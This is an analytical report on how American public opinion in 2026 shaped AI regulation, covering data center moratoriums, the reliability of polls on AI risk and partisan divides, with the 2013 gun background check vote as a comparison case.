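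Policy matched opinion more often on more salient issues, and salience was among the largest influences. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a later study of immigration and health care, confirmed the overall mismatch with newer data but found some improvement on seven salient policies. States were also more likely to match policy to opinion when the majority was lopsided. AI rules have lopsided majority support, at least for general statements, but the issue is not salient.

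These studies rely on surveys, so some of the mismatch could come from people telling pollsters they support policies they would not vote for. Matsusaka (2024) avoided this problem by using referendums in which citizens voted on whether to keep laws their legislators had considered. Across 4,094 legislative votes on 32 laws in nine states, legislators sided with the majority in their district 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This figure excludes bills that never reached a vote, and many popular proposals fail before that stage.

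### Background checks for gun buyers

The clearest case of a popular proposal failing in Congress is the 2013 attempt to expand background checks on gun buyers. Federal law requires licensed gun dealers to check whether a buyer has a criminal record or another legal bar to owning a gun, but in 2013 it did not require most private sellers to do so. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. In polls over the following months, about 90% of respondents supported checks on all gun buyers, including large majorities of Republicans and gun owners.

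Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, both had high ratings from the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun-rights group. They wrote a compromise amendment that extended background checks to sales at gun shows and over the internet but exempted many private transfers, such as those between relatives. It also prohibited a national gun registry. The NRA opposed it anyway. On April 17, 2013, the Senate voted 54 to 46 in favor, six short of the 60 votes it needed. Four Republicans voted yes and five Democrats voted no, including the majority leader, Harry Reid, who supported the measure but changed his vote so that he could bring it up again.

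Public reaction to the defeat was much weaker than support for the policy. When the Pew Research Center and The Washington Post asked Americans how they felt about the vote, 47% were disappointed or angry, while 39% were relieved or very happy. The question described the bill as gun control legislation, which may have put off some people who liked background checks. People who put gun rights first were also more likely to act on their views. In January 2013, Pew found that 23% of them had given money to a group active on gun policy, compared with 5% of those who put gun control first.

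Support for gun background checks also shrank when people had to vote on a specific law. In 2016 Maine rejected a background check measure by about 52% to 48%, and Nevada approved one with barely half the vote, though national polls still showed overwhelming support. Washington State had passed its measure more comfortably in 2014, with 59%. Support for AI guardrails could shrink similarly once opponents have the text of a bill to attack.

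Congress passed a gun law in 2022 after another school massacre, in Uvalde, Texas. The law added checks on the juvenile records of buyers under 21 and clarified which sellers need a license, but it did not require checks on every sale. Nine years of very high public support had led to a law, though a narrower one than most people wanted.

The Senate probably would not have voted on background checks in 2013 without the public concern that followed Sandy Hook, and a simple majority of senators supported the amendment. It failed because of the 60-vote threshold, which an AI bill would also face. Several states, including Colorado and Connecticut, passed background check laws that year. Supporting gun laws was risky for legislators, though. In Colorado, gun-rights supporters forced recall elections that removed two state senators who had backed the new laws.

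AI companies would struggle to organize a recall like that, because they have no equivalent of the NRA's committed voters. Gun owners also have outsized influence in the Senate, because many live in rural states that have two senators despite their small populations. And the parties had taken opposing sides on guns long before 2013, but had not yet done so on AI in 2026.

These differences make an open defeat for a popular AI bill less likely than the gun case would suggest, but they do less to prevent a weak bill. The NRA had to win a recorded vote on a proposal that most Americans understood, but an AI company could publicly support a testing law while its lobbyists persuaded a committee to narrow the definition of the models that need testing.

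## The view that public pressure leads to the wrong rules

Another group of critics accepts that angry voters can get rules passed, but worries about what those rules will do. Some are AI safety advocates, who fear that anger about jobs and power bills will crowd out rules on dangerous AI systems. Others are libertarians and industry allies, who think the anger is largely unfounded and will block useful technology. Both point to the limits on data centers that spread across the country in 2026. Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, counted 173 new data center moratoriums (temporary legal halts on building) in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025.

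### Why some safety advocates distrust popular anger

In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting the construction of large AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes a broad AI law. That law would have to make AI safe, spread its economic gains and stop it from raising utility prices. Hashim thought the bill was poorly designed. It did not define "safe" or include a route to an international treaty, although a halt in the United States could push AI development into countries with weaker rules. The bill addressed that problem only through export controls.

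Hashim gave the bill almost no chance of passing, but thought it showed who leads the movement against AI. He called traditional safety concerns "a very junior partner" in it. He also quoted the policy writer Anton Leicht, who said that environmental and labor groups have bigger lobbies and constituencies than catastrophic risk does, and will prevail when there are trade-offs. If a committee had the votes for only one demanding provision in an AI bill, unions and environmental groups could fill the hearing room to support one on power bills, while far fewer people would turn up to demand that companies test whether their models can help make biological weapons.

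The partners also distrust each other. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development." In primaries in North Carolina and California, safety advocates were at odds with progressives who gave existential risks little weight.

Fear of losing jobs may not help safety advocates much either. Leicht argued in *AI & Jobs*, written around August 2025, that it was a mistake to count on job losses to build support for strong AI regulation, because parties can respond to that fear in other ways. Republicans could promote the blue-collar jobs that AI construction creates and play down white-collar losses in Democratic cities. Democrats had more reason to attack AI companies but few measures that would protect jobs. Wage insurance or retraining might help laid-off workers without making AI models safer.

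Part of this forecast has proved wrong. Leicht expected Republicans to present data centers as good news, but by August 2026 candidates in both parties were running ads against them, according to *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), an analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank. The broader point still holds, since a politician can oppose data centers without taking a position on AI models.

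### The argument that the backlash is a moral panic

A moral panic is an episode of public alarm that far exceeds the actual threat. In a 2013 law review article, the policy analyst Adam Thierer called moral panics about new technologies "technopanics" and argued that they lead officials to restrict a technology because of inflated fears, which deprives people of its benefits.

Christian Britschgi treated opposition to data centers as a moral panic in the libertarian magazine Reason the day after the midterms. He wrote that data centers had barely been an issue a year earlier, and that Donald Trump was perhaps the only national politician still saying anything good about them. Britschgi objects that public anger drives both parties to obstruct something he considers beneficial, whereas safety advocates complain that the anger is not directed at the real dangers of AI.

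Opinion did change quickly. Brookings cites a September 2025 poll in which 44% supported building data centers and 42% opposed it. In a 2026 poll, 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing. The questions differed, so the real change may be smaller.

A fast change is weak evidence of panic, though, because the industry was growing fast too. Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that US data center capacity had grown by nearly 30% by late November 2026, and that this accounted for more than a third of the growth in the country's power demand. The demand is real, though people may overestimate its effect on their bills. To show that this is a panic, Britschgi would have to show that the effects on bills, water and air are small, which is hard because companies keep much of the data private and estimates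 vary greatly, as Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) points out.

### What a ban does, and what it leaves alone

The effect of a local moratorium depends on how far along a project is. A developer that already has its permits can usually keep building, while one that needs a permit during the pause has to wait. A developer that hasn't settled on a site can go elsewhere. Goldman Sachs notes that developers frequently apply in several regions at once and proceed only at the most favorable site. When a county lifts its moratorium, it may impose conditions that raise a project's cost without stopping it, such as paying for grid upgrades or changing the cooling design.

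Most local moratoriums on data centers have delayed very little. *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) describes a project-by-project check by the research firm SemiAnalysis. About 21 gigawatts of planned capacity, roughly the output of 21 large nuclear reactors, lay in areas with moratoriums, but only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. The other moratoriums did not cover the project's site or permit, or did not affect its timeline.

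Local opposition can also hold up data center projects without a formal ban. Data Center Watch, which tracks political risks to these projects, counted 75 projects worth $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026).

State pauses reach further than local ones. New York paused state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers that use at least 50 megawatts. Texas began auditing projects waiting to connect to its grid in August and froze state environmental permits in September. SemiAnalysis expects Texas to provide close to 30% of the capacity that the country adds in 2028 (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*).

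None of these measures regulates AI models. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes the pauses as giving officials time to write rules on matters such as land use, infrastructure, water and electricity. A company that follows such rules can still train a model in the building without testing it for dangerous abilities, protecting it from theft or letting outsiders inspect it. The "oversight" that Brookings recommends instead of moratoriums also applies to the facilities rather than the models.

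### The Goldman Sachs estimate

On November 4, the morning after the midterms, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of US data center capacity, as Hashim reported. Thomas (2026) reached a similar figure in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* by adding up planned projects in nine states whose governor or governor-elect had promised or imposed a pause.

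The 45% estimate concerns planned capacity and counts a project that opens six months late as affected, so it does not mean that the country will build 45% fewer data centers. Many planned projects would not have opened on time anyway. Goldman Sachs expects about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year to open on time, and a smaller share of what is due later. Some planned projects will never be built. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that requests to connect to the Texas grid exceeded 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centers. That is more than seven times the data center capacity that Thomas found under construction in the whole country.

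The effects would also take time to appear. A data center typically takes 18 to 24 months to build after the developer gets its permits, so delaying a permit from January 2027 to January 2028 would move the opening from about the second half of 2028 to the second half of 2029. Barkin and colleagues found that roughly three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 largest state markets was under construction, but most of the capacity due nationally in 2028 was not. Three weeks after its warning, Goldman Sachs still thought another 52 gigawatts could come online in 2028, although it said policy changes after the election might moderate growth.

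### Whether slower building buys time

These forecasts cover buildings and electricity, not how fast AI models improve. Data centers affect that pace because they supply compute, the computing power that companies use to develop and run AI. With less compute, companies can run fewer experiments and can train only smaller models. Some people who fear advanced AI welcome limits on data centers, even when the reasons are local, because a delay gives researchers and governments more time to prepare.

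How much time a pause would gain depends on how companies divide their compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap on the share of compute that companies use to make models more capable. In their example of a company without a cap, that share is 64%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year.

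A hypothetical company that uses 64 of its 100 units of compute for this research, and plans to double its total to 200, shows how a building pause differs from a cap:

| | Total compute | Compute for making models more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion goes as planned | 200 | 128 |
| Pauses hold up 10% of the new capacity | 190 | 122 |
| Pauses hold up 45% of the new capacity | 155 | 99 |
| Expansion goes as planned, with a 15% cap | 200 | 30 |

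Even if pauses delayed 45% of the new capacity, which is an extreme reading of Goldman's figure, the company would have 50% more compute for this research than it has today. The cap would cut its research compute by more than half. The company could also protect its research by serving fewer customers, so a pause might slow AI development less than the table suggests.

MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, expect companies to do the opposite. They argue that AI developers spend so much on training mainly because their rivals do. As compute becomes scarcer and training more expensive, each company has less reason to fear that a rival will pull ahead, so all of them can move compute from training to serving paying customers. This argument depends on their belief that existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses.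 A company that expects its next model to automate AI research would have good reason to put training first.

A delay also does little good unless someone uses the time. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to spend it setting up more durable controls. A state that pauses construction to study its water supply is not setting up such controls. A pause might even weaken the case for slowing AI deliberately. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has a large enough lead over China to slow frontier development, with about nine times as much AI compute. Limits on building would reduce that lead, while a cap on research would not.

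### Data centers as a stand-in for AI

Brookings analysts answer the wrong-target argument differently, saying that people fight data centers because they have no other way to fight AI. Companies decide when to release a model, but a data center needs local permits, so a paralegal who fears that AI will take her job can speak against one at a zoning hearing. If the analysts are right, politicians might be able to turn some of this opposition into support for rules on AI itself.

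The evidence that opposition to data centers stands in for distrust of AI is thin, and consists largely of commentators' interpretations. The polls that Brookings cites also fit the simpler explanation that people are worried about their bills, since 77% of respondents worried that data centers would raise their electricity rates. Researchers could test the two explanations in places where developers agree to pay for the power plants and lines they need. Opposition should fade there if it is mostly about bills, but continue if it stands in for distrust of AI.

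Safety advocates could also try to get their rules passed as part of a package. A commenter on Hashim's article argued that cheap energy and secure jobs are compatible with protection against existential risk, and that safety advocates should make trades with left-wing populists to win their trust. The commenter thought Sanders was well placed to connect the two groups, because nobody suspects him of hyping the industry's products when he talks about extinction. Some people already want the same policy for different reasons. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) describes friends of the blogger who know little about AI safety but support a slowdown because they worry about jobs. Safety advocates would still face the danger Leicht identified, that their demands would be the first to be dropped in a trade-off.

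### What the rules contain

The best test of both camps' claims is the content of the bills and orders that politicians support under public pressure. If the safety advocates' fear is correct, these politicians will only limit data centers or promise to protect jobs. If coalitions work, the same politicians will also back testing, security and outside oversight of frontier models. Blanket bans would support the charge of moral panic, while conditions that make developers pay for the costs they impose would count against it.

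The promises of newly elected governors fit the safety advocates' fear. Gina Hinojosa of Texas wants a moratorium on data centers until new laws give communities a say, protect household utility bills and end the centers' tax incentives. Amy Acton of Ohio would require data centers to use union labor, cover all their utility costs and supply their own energy. None of these conditions concerns AI models. New York's record is more mixed, because Governor Hochul has paused data center permits but also signed the weakened RAISE Act on AI safety.

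The same promises fit the moral panic argument less well. Barkin and colleagues found that nine of 20 nominees for governor in states with large building plans wanted a pause and the other 11 wanted only conditions. They expected most of the conditions to change the price and terms of building but still let developers proceed. Thomas likewise stressed that the new governors had promised pauses and new rules, not bans. A pause can still have much the same effect as a ban if legislators never agree on the rules that would end it. That could happen in Texas and Ohio, where Hinojosa and Acton, both Democrats, face Republican opposition in the legislature.

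Federal legislation will be a better test of this view, because Congress can regulate AI models nationwide. Hashim expected a law in early 2027, after the midterms, that would require the most powerful models to be tested and approved. If Congress passes only protections for electricity customers, the safety advocates will have been right to worry.

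## What polls show about AI risk, and how far the answers depend on the question

All three views of public concern rely on polls, but people who have never thought about AI regulation may make up an answer on the spot. People with firm views should give much the same answer when a pollster changes the wording or asks again a few months later. The polls of 2026 allow a rough check of both kinds of consistency.

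People with firm views should give much the same answer when a pollster changes the wording or asks again a few months later. The 2026 polls allow a rough check of whether answers about AI risk change in either case.

### The main polls of 2026

The safest polls to compare use probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random. Several organizations recruit standing panels this way. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) covers 5,119 adults surveyed from February 17 to 23. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) covers 1,330 citizens surveyed from February 17 to March 20. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers 3,270 adults surveyed in May by Gallup and Bentley University. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research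 organization NORC, conducted from September 24 to 28.

Other pollsters draw a new random sample each time. The Quinnipiac University Poll, which published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on September 30, calls random phone numbers. Fox News sampled 1,002 registered voters from a national voter file in mid-May and interviewed most of them by phone, according to Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). YouGov instead uses an opt-in panel, which anyone can join. Its September poll for The Economist appears in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

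| Subject | Poll | Question, slightly shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Pew, February | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 63%, right pace 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Pace | AP-NORC, September | Is AI in the U.S. developing too fast, too slow or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Pace | Quinnipiac, September | What should U.S. AI companies do? (four options) | Slow down 47%, stop until someone can evaluate safety 30% |
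| Harm | Annenberg, February–March | What will AI's impact on the U.S. be over 10 years? | Negative 42%, equal 32%, positive 17% |
| Harm | Gallup, May | Does AI do more harm, more good or equal amounts? | More harm 39%, equal 52%, more good 9% |
| Harm | Quinnipiac, September | Will AI do more harm or good in your day-to-day life? | More harm 53%, more good 34% |
| Harm | YouGov, September | How serious are the risks of AI? | Very serious: Democrats 53%, independents 45%, Republicans 29% |
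| Human survival | Quinnipiac, September | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so or not at all 25% |
| Support for rules | Annenberg, February–March | Has the government done too little, about the right amount or too much to regulate AI? | Too little 65%, right amount 26%, too much 8% |
| Support for rules | Fox News, May | How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? | Extremely 40%, very 37% |
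| Support for rules | Quinnipiac, September | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows AI down? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| Support for rules | Navigator, October | Do you want more or less regulation of AI? | More 66%, less 12% |
| Trust | Pew, February | How confident are you in the government to regulate AI effectively? | Not too much or no confidence 67% |
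| Trust | AP-NORC, September | Which party would handle AI better? | Democrats 23%, Republicans 21%, neither 39% |
| Trust | Navigator, October | Which three do you most trust to regulate AI? | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international body 21%, none 17% |

The share of people who think AI is moving too quickly barely depends on who asks or how. It was between 59% and 64% in four polls with different wording, samples and dates. Fox News found that 59% of voters held this view in January, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and YouGov put the share at 63% in July. The share who thought the pace was about right varied more, from 19% to 33%, partly because Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 16% of people chose it.

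### Middle answers, leading statements and prompted fears

Answers to the harm questions vary much more. Roser (*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, 2026) compared five polls with probability samples and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. Quinnipiac's March poll had no middle answer, and 55% expected more harm than good while 34% expected more good. When Gallup offered "equal amounts" in May, 39% expected more harm and 9% expected more good.

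More people are negative than positive in both polls, by more than four to one in Gallup's and less than two to one in Quinnipiac's. Some of the difference may be because Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac about people's own lives. Still, the positive share differs by 25 points between the polls and the negative share by only 16, so people who choose the middle answer are probably not all pessimists, and many seem to have mixed feelings.

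Agree/disagree questions have a different problem, which is that some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement. In June, 84% of likely voters polled by the AI Policy Institute agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems as they become more powerful, and that Congress should ensure that someone addresses it. But the statement contains two claims and presents the first as fact. Someone who doubts the risk but likes congressional oversight has no good answer, and will probably agree.

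People can also express concern about a danger when a poll names it, even if they would not have raised it themselves. Navigator Research gave people a list of possible harms from AI, from cyberattacks to higher energy costs, and a majority said they were concerned about every one. When they had to pick two, 44% chose safety and security as one of them. That figure doesn't show how many fear extinction, because the category included scams and cyberattacks as well as threats to humanity.

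Quinnipiac's finding that 73% are concerned about human survival therefore needs some care, because people can be "somewhat concerned" about a possibility that a pollster has just described while barely believing in it. Roser takes the finding to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk of AI threatening humanity's survival, which may be true. The 38% who were very concerned are better evidence of serious fear, and that is a remarkably high share for a danger that many people would have called science fiction a few years earlier.

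People also worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked them to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same ranking in September. A law against misuse would therefore match public concern at least as well as one aimed at loss of control.

### One survey with several framings

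The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is useful for studying wording because it asked 1,007 likely voters about similar policies in several ways on June 10 and 11. The institute campaigns for AI oversight and used an opt-in panel, but it published every question. Three of them paired the same options differently:

| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
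| Guardrails or a temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

Of these voters, 63% chose a ban over no regulation, but only 21% chose one over guardrails, so a newspaper could truthfully report either figure as the share who chose a ban. At least 42% of voters (63 minus 21) chose the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. Most of them presumably like guardrails best and would accept a ban to avoid having no rules. An advocate who quoted the 63% as support for a ban would be including these people, who would probably rather have guardrails.

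Support for banning data centers also depended on the alternative offered. When the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, 57% chose a local ban, but only 38% did when the alternative came with AI guardrails. This suggests that rules on AI could persuade some opponents to accept construction. However, the guardrails option also promised job protections such as retraining, so it isn't clear which part lowered support for a ban.

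The institute also reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings. It says it paired policy options with their strongest objections, but the full wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that the question with 78% support described guardrails against bioweapons and AI that evades human control, and mentioned no drawbacks. The question with 59% support included critics' warnings about government influence over private companies and slower American AI development.

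Even so, the 19-point difference doesn't measure the effect of wording alone, because the policies differed too. The 59% figure was for government experts testing models for national security risks, while the 78% figure was for broad safety and security requirements. The institute says it used split-sample experiments, in which different groups receive different wordings. But the published results show no such split for these eight questions, so everyone seems to have answered all of them. People who have just endorsed oversight may want to stay consistent in their next answer.

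Academic researchers can separate these effects better with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two hypothetical policies whose features vary at random. Because each feature varies separately, researchers can estimate how much each one changes people's choices. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a conjoint experiment that varies whether a proposed regulation aims at safety or innovation, comes from governments or technology firms, and applies nationally or internationally.

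Another pollster's survey, taken a week later, gives a rough idea of how much the answer options matter. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment. The AI Policy Institute found 65% support for a formal safety review before release. Verasight's question had no neutral answer, whereas the institute presented arguments for and against and let people say they were not sure. Among the 84% who took a side in the institute's poll, support was 77%, so the "not sure" answer accounts for about half of the gap. The arguments and the differences in reviewers and samples could all have contributed to the rest.

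### Whether support survives a mention of costs

Several polls that mention the drawbacks of AI rules still find large majorities in favor. Skeptics attribute support for the rules to questions that leave the drawbacks out. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted safety standards even if they slow AI down. In a Gallup survey, 80% wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). When Fox News asked voters to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation, 80% chose protection.

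These margins are impressive, but slower development is a strange drawback to test, because more than 60% of Americans already think AI is moving too fast and would see it as a benefit. A harder test would be to ask people to give up something they want. In Annenberg's survey, 57% expected AI to help medical research, so a pollster could ask whether respondents would accept a safety rule that delayed new treatments by two years.

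Losing ground to China is a more realistic drawback, and the polls are less clear about it. Vigers and Lall report that 79% think it is important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, which is hard to reconcile with the 80% who would accept slower development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives some indication of which people would put first. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China.

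The AI Policy Institute came closest to testing the China argument. Its question about shared international safety standards included opponents' warning that adversaries like China would continue without restrictions. The standards had 55% support and 26% opposition, with 49% support among Republicans. Overall support was lower than for any of the institute's domestic safety proposals, but the warning about China may not be the reason. In the Fox News poll, voters split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI at all, so many people may dislike international agreements in general.

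### What opt-in panels get wrong

Opt-in panels are cheap, but some members click through surveys quickly to collect a reward, and their careless answers can make rare opinions look common. Roser excluded opt-in polls and cites an extreme example from one, in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew asked the same question on its randomly recruited panel and found 3%.

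Opt-in sampling often causes only small errors in measuring common opinions. YouGov's opt-in panel and Pew's random panel both found that 63% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. The AI Policy Institute defends its own opt-in panel by noting that YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because two opt-in panels can share the same errors.

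The institute's results by age look suspicious. It found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and older, which it calls the widest demographic split in its study. But Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found no such split in June, when 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, about the same share as among those 65 and older. The AP-NORC poll found people under 30 more concerned about AI's pace than those 60 or older. In Gallup's poll, 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults.

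The institute may still be right that young people are less keen on AI regulation. Fox News polled a random sample and found that 69% of voters under 30 considered it urgent, compared with 84% of those 65 and over. Young adults could well be worried about AI but doubt that the government would help.

### How much the answers change over time

Annenberg provides the best evidence on whether individuals keep the same opinion. It surveyed the same 1,241 people in February and March and again in June and July. On AI's expected impact on the country, the correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean that the first answer did not help predict the second.

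If people had answered at random, the correlation would be close to zero, so most respondents evidently had some real attitude toward AI. The correlation is also about the same as the 0.66 for how often people said they used AI, a fact about their own lives, although their use may have changed between surveys. But the calculation leaves out about 12% of the people surveyed twice, mainly those who were unsure at least once, and they presumably had the weakest views. Annenberg did not publish a correlation for support for regulation, which could be less stable than a general feeling about AI.

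Attitudes toward AI among the public as a whole were also steady. The share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, but a change this small could easily be chance. The share expecting AI to harm the country did not rise, yet opposition to new local data centers rose from 49% to 61%. This counts against the idea that people oppose data centers mainly because they distrust AI, since distrust should then have risen along with opposition. But people who already distrusted AI may only recently have found a local project to oppose.

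Other pollsters who repeated a question found mostly modest changes:

| Poll | Answer | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | Want more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Pew | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 62% (2024) | 67% (February 2026) |

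The share in Gallup's poll rose eight points in a year, returning to almost exactly its 2023 level. Pew's polls show the public becoming more pessimistic over a longer period. In 2021, people who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one, though Pew introduced the question differently in 2021.

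During 2026, Americans' opinions about AI changed much less than the priority they gave it as a political issue. The share who put AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress tripled between December 2025 and October 2026, according to Navigator. Most of the people who gave AI a higher priority had probably already been worried about it.

### Whom people want to make the rules

Whom people want to regulate AI depends heavily on the options a poll offers. The AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, but it did not offer independent experts, who come first whenever pollsters include them. Independent experts led Navigator's list with 48%, and Vigers and Lall report that 72% wanted them to test AI systems before release, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for each company. A law that relied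 on outside auditors might therefore be more popular than one that gave the same job to a federal agency.

Questions about who should be responsible for AI get different answers from questions about whom people trust. In the Fox News poll, 54% said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, slightly more than the 51% who said so about the federal government. But Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may think that whoever builds something should make it safe, whether or not they trust the builder.

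Many people don't know enough to answer specific questions about AI. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the U.S. government or Anthropic more to decide if a particular Anthropic model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Yet 80% in the same survey said the federal government should be able to block the release of an AI system that it found risky. The public is fairly clear that someone should check powerful AI models, but its views will give legislators little guidance on how the checks should work.

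Apparent support for federal preemption also depends on how the answers are grouped. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 20% would let states set their own AI rules, 50% would let them do so until Congress passes a law, and 16% would bar them from regulating AI. The institute adds the first two groups and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. An opponent of state laws could just as fairly add the last two and say that 66% would accept a federal law replacing state rules.

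### Whether opinion is splitting by party

Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled various issues better than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap is large, but it was the smallest for any issue tested, and on that basis Annenberg's researchers called the lack of party division over AI "particularly striking." A question that names the two candidates may mostly measure party loyalty.

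Questions about AI itself produce party gaps of very different sizes:

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society (University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026)) | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| Prefer guardrails to no regulation (AI Policy Institute, June) | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| Put protecting the public before innovation (Fox News, May) | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, June, in Roser) | 56% | 49% | 7 |
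| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator, October) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, June–July) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI risks are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 |

The gap between the first and last rows is probably due largely to which answers each pollster counted. The Wisconsin figure includes everyone who saw at least some risk, while YouGov's includes only people who chose the strongest answer. The choice of answers also matters, though less, in the AI Policy Institute's survey. Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to be "mostly concerned" about AI, but only 9 points more likely to be concerned overall.

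Answers to some questions can also reflect people's views of the president. Saying that the government has done too little on AI means criticizing the Trump administration, which Republicans have reason to avoid. Pew found that in 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, under Trump, the share had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats.

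The best way to test whether a partisan split is growing is with a repeated question that does not mention the government, such as Pew's on whether people are more concerned than excited about AI. In June 2025, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. A year later, the share had risen to 56% among Democrats and barely changed among Republicans, widening the gap from one point to seven. Annenberg's partisan gap on regulation was essentially unchanged, at 24 points in the spring and 22 in the summer.

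Republicans and Democrats may be dividing faster over AI companies. Their views of the companies were similar in 2024, but Democrats had turned sharply against them by May 2026, according to the Axios Harris poll, cited in The Washington Times (2026).

A slow partisan split is therefore more likely than a sudden one. Majorities of Republicans still want more regulation, and YouGov's September figures don't show that they have stopped worrying about AI. But if the people who feel most strongly are increasingly Democrats, a Republican senator who votes against an AI safety bill will have less to fear from his own voters than the overall polls suggest.

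## How events, news coverage and insiders' warnings raise attention

During 2026, Americans' opinions about AI changed little, but the share who named it among their top five issues for politicians tripled. If that extra attention came from people's own experience, such as a lost job or a higher power bill, legislators can expect the pressure to continue, but if it came from the news or from party leaders, it may fade when editors and politicians turn to other subjects.

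### How news coverage sets priorities

During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much coverage each issue got in the news outlets that served the town. The voters' ranking of the issues was almost identical to the ranking by coverage, with a correlation of 0.97. In their 1972 paper, McCombs and Shaw argued that readers learn how important an issue is from the amount and position of the news about it. They called this effect agenda-setting.

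The correlation covers only five issues, so it is less impressive than it looks. It also can't show who influenced whom, since editors try to cover what their readers care about. In the early 1980s, Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder addressed that problem by having people watch a week of newscasts to which the researchers had added stories on one subject, such as weaknesses in national defense. Viewers then rated that subject as more important.

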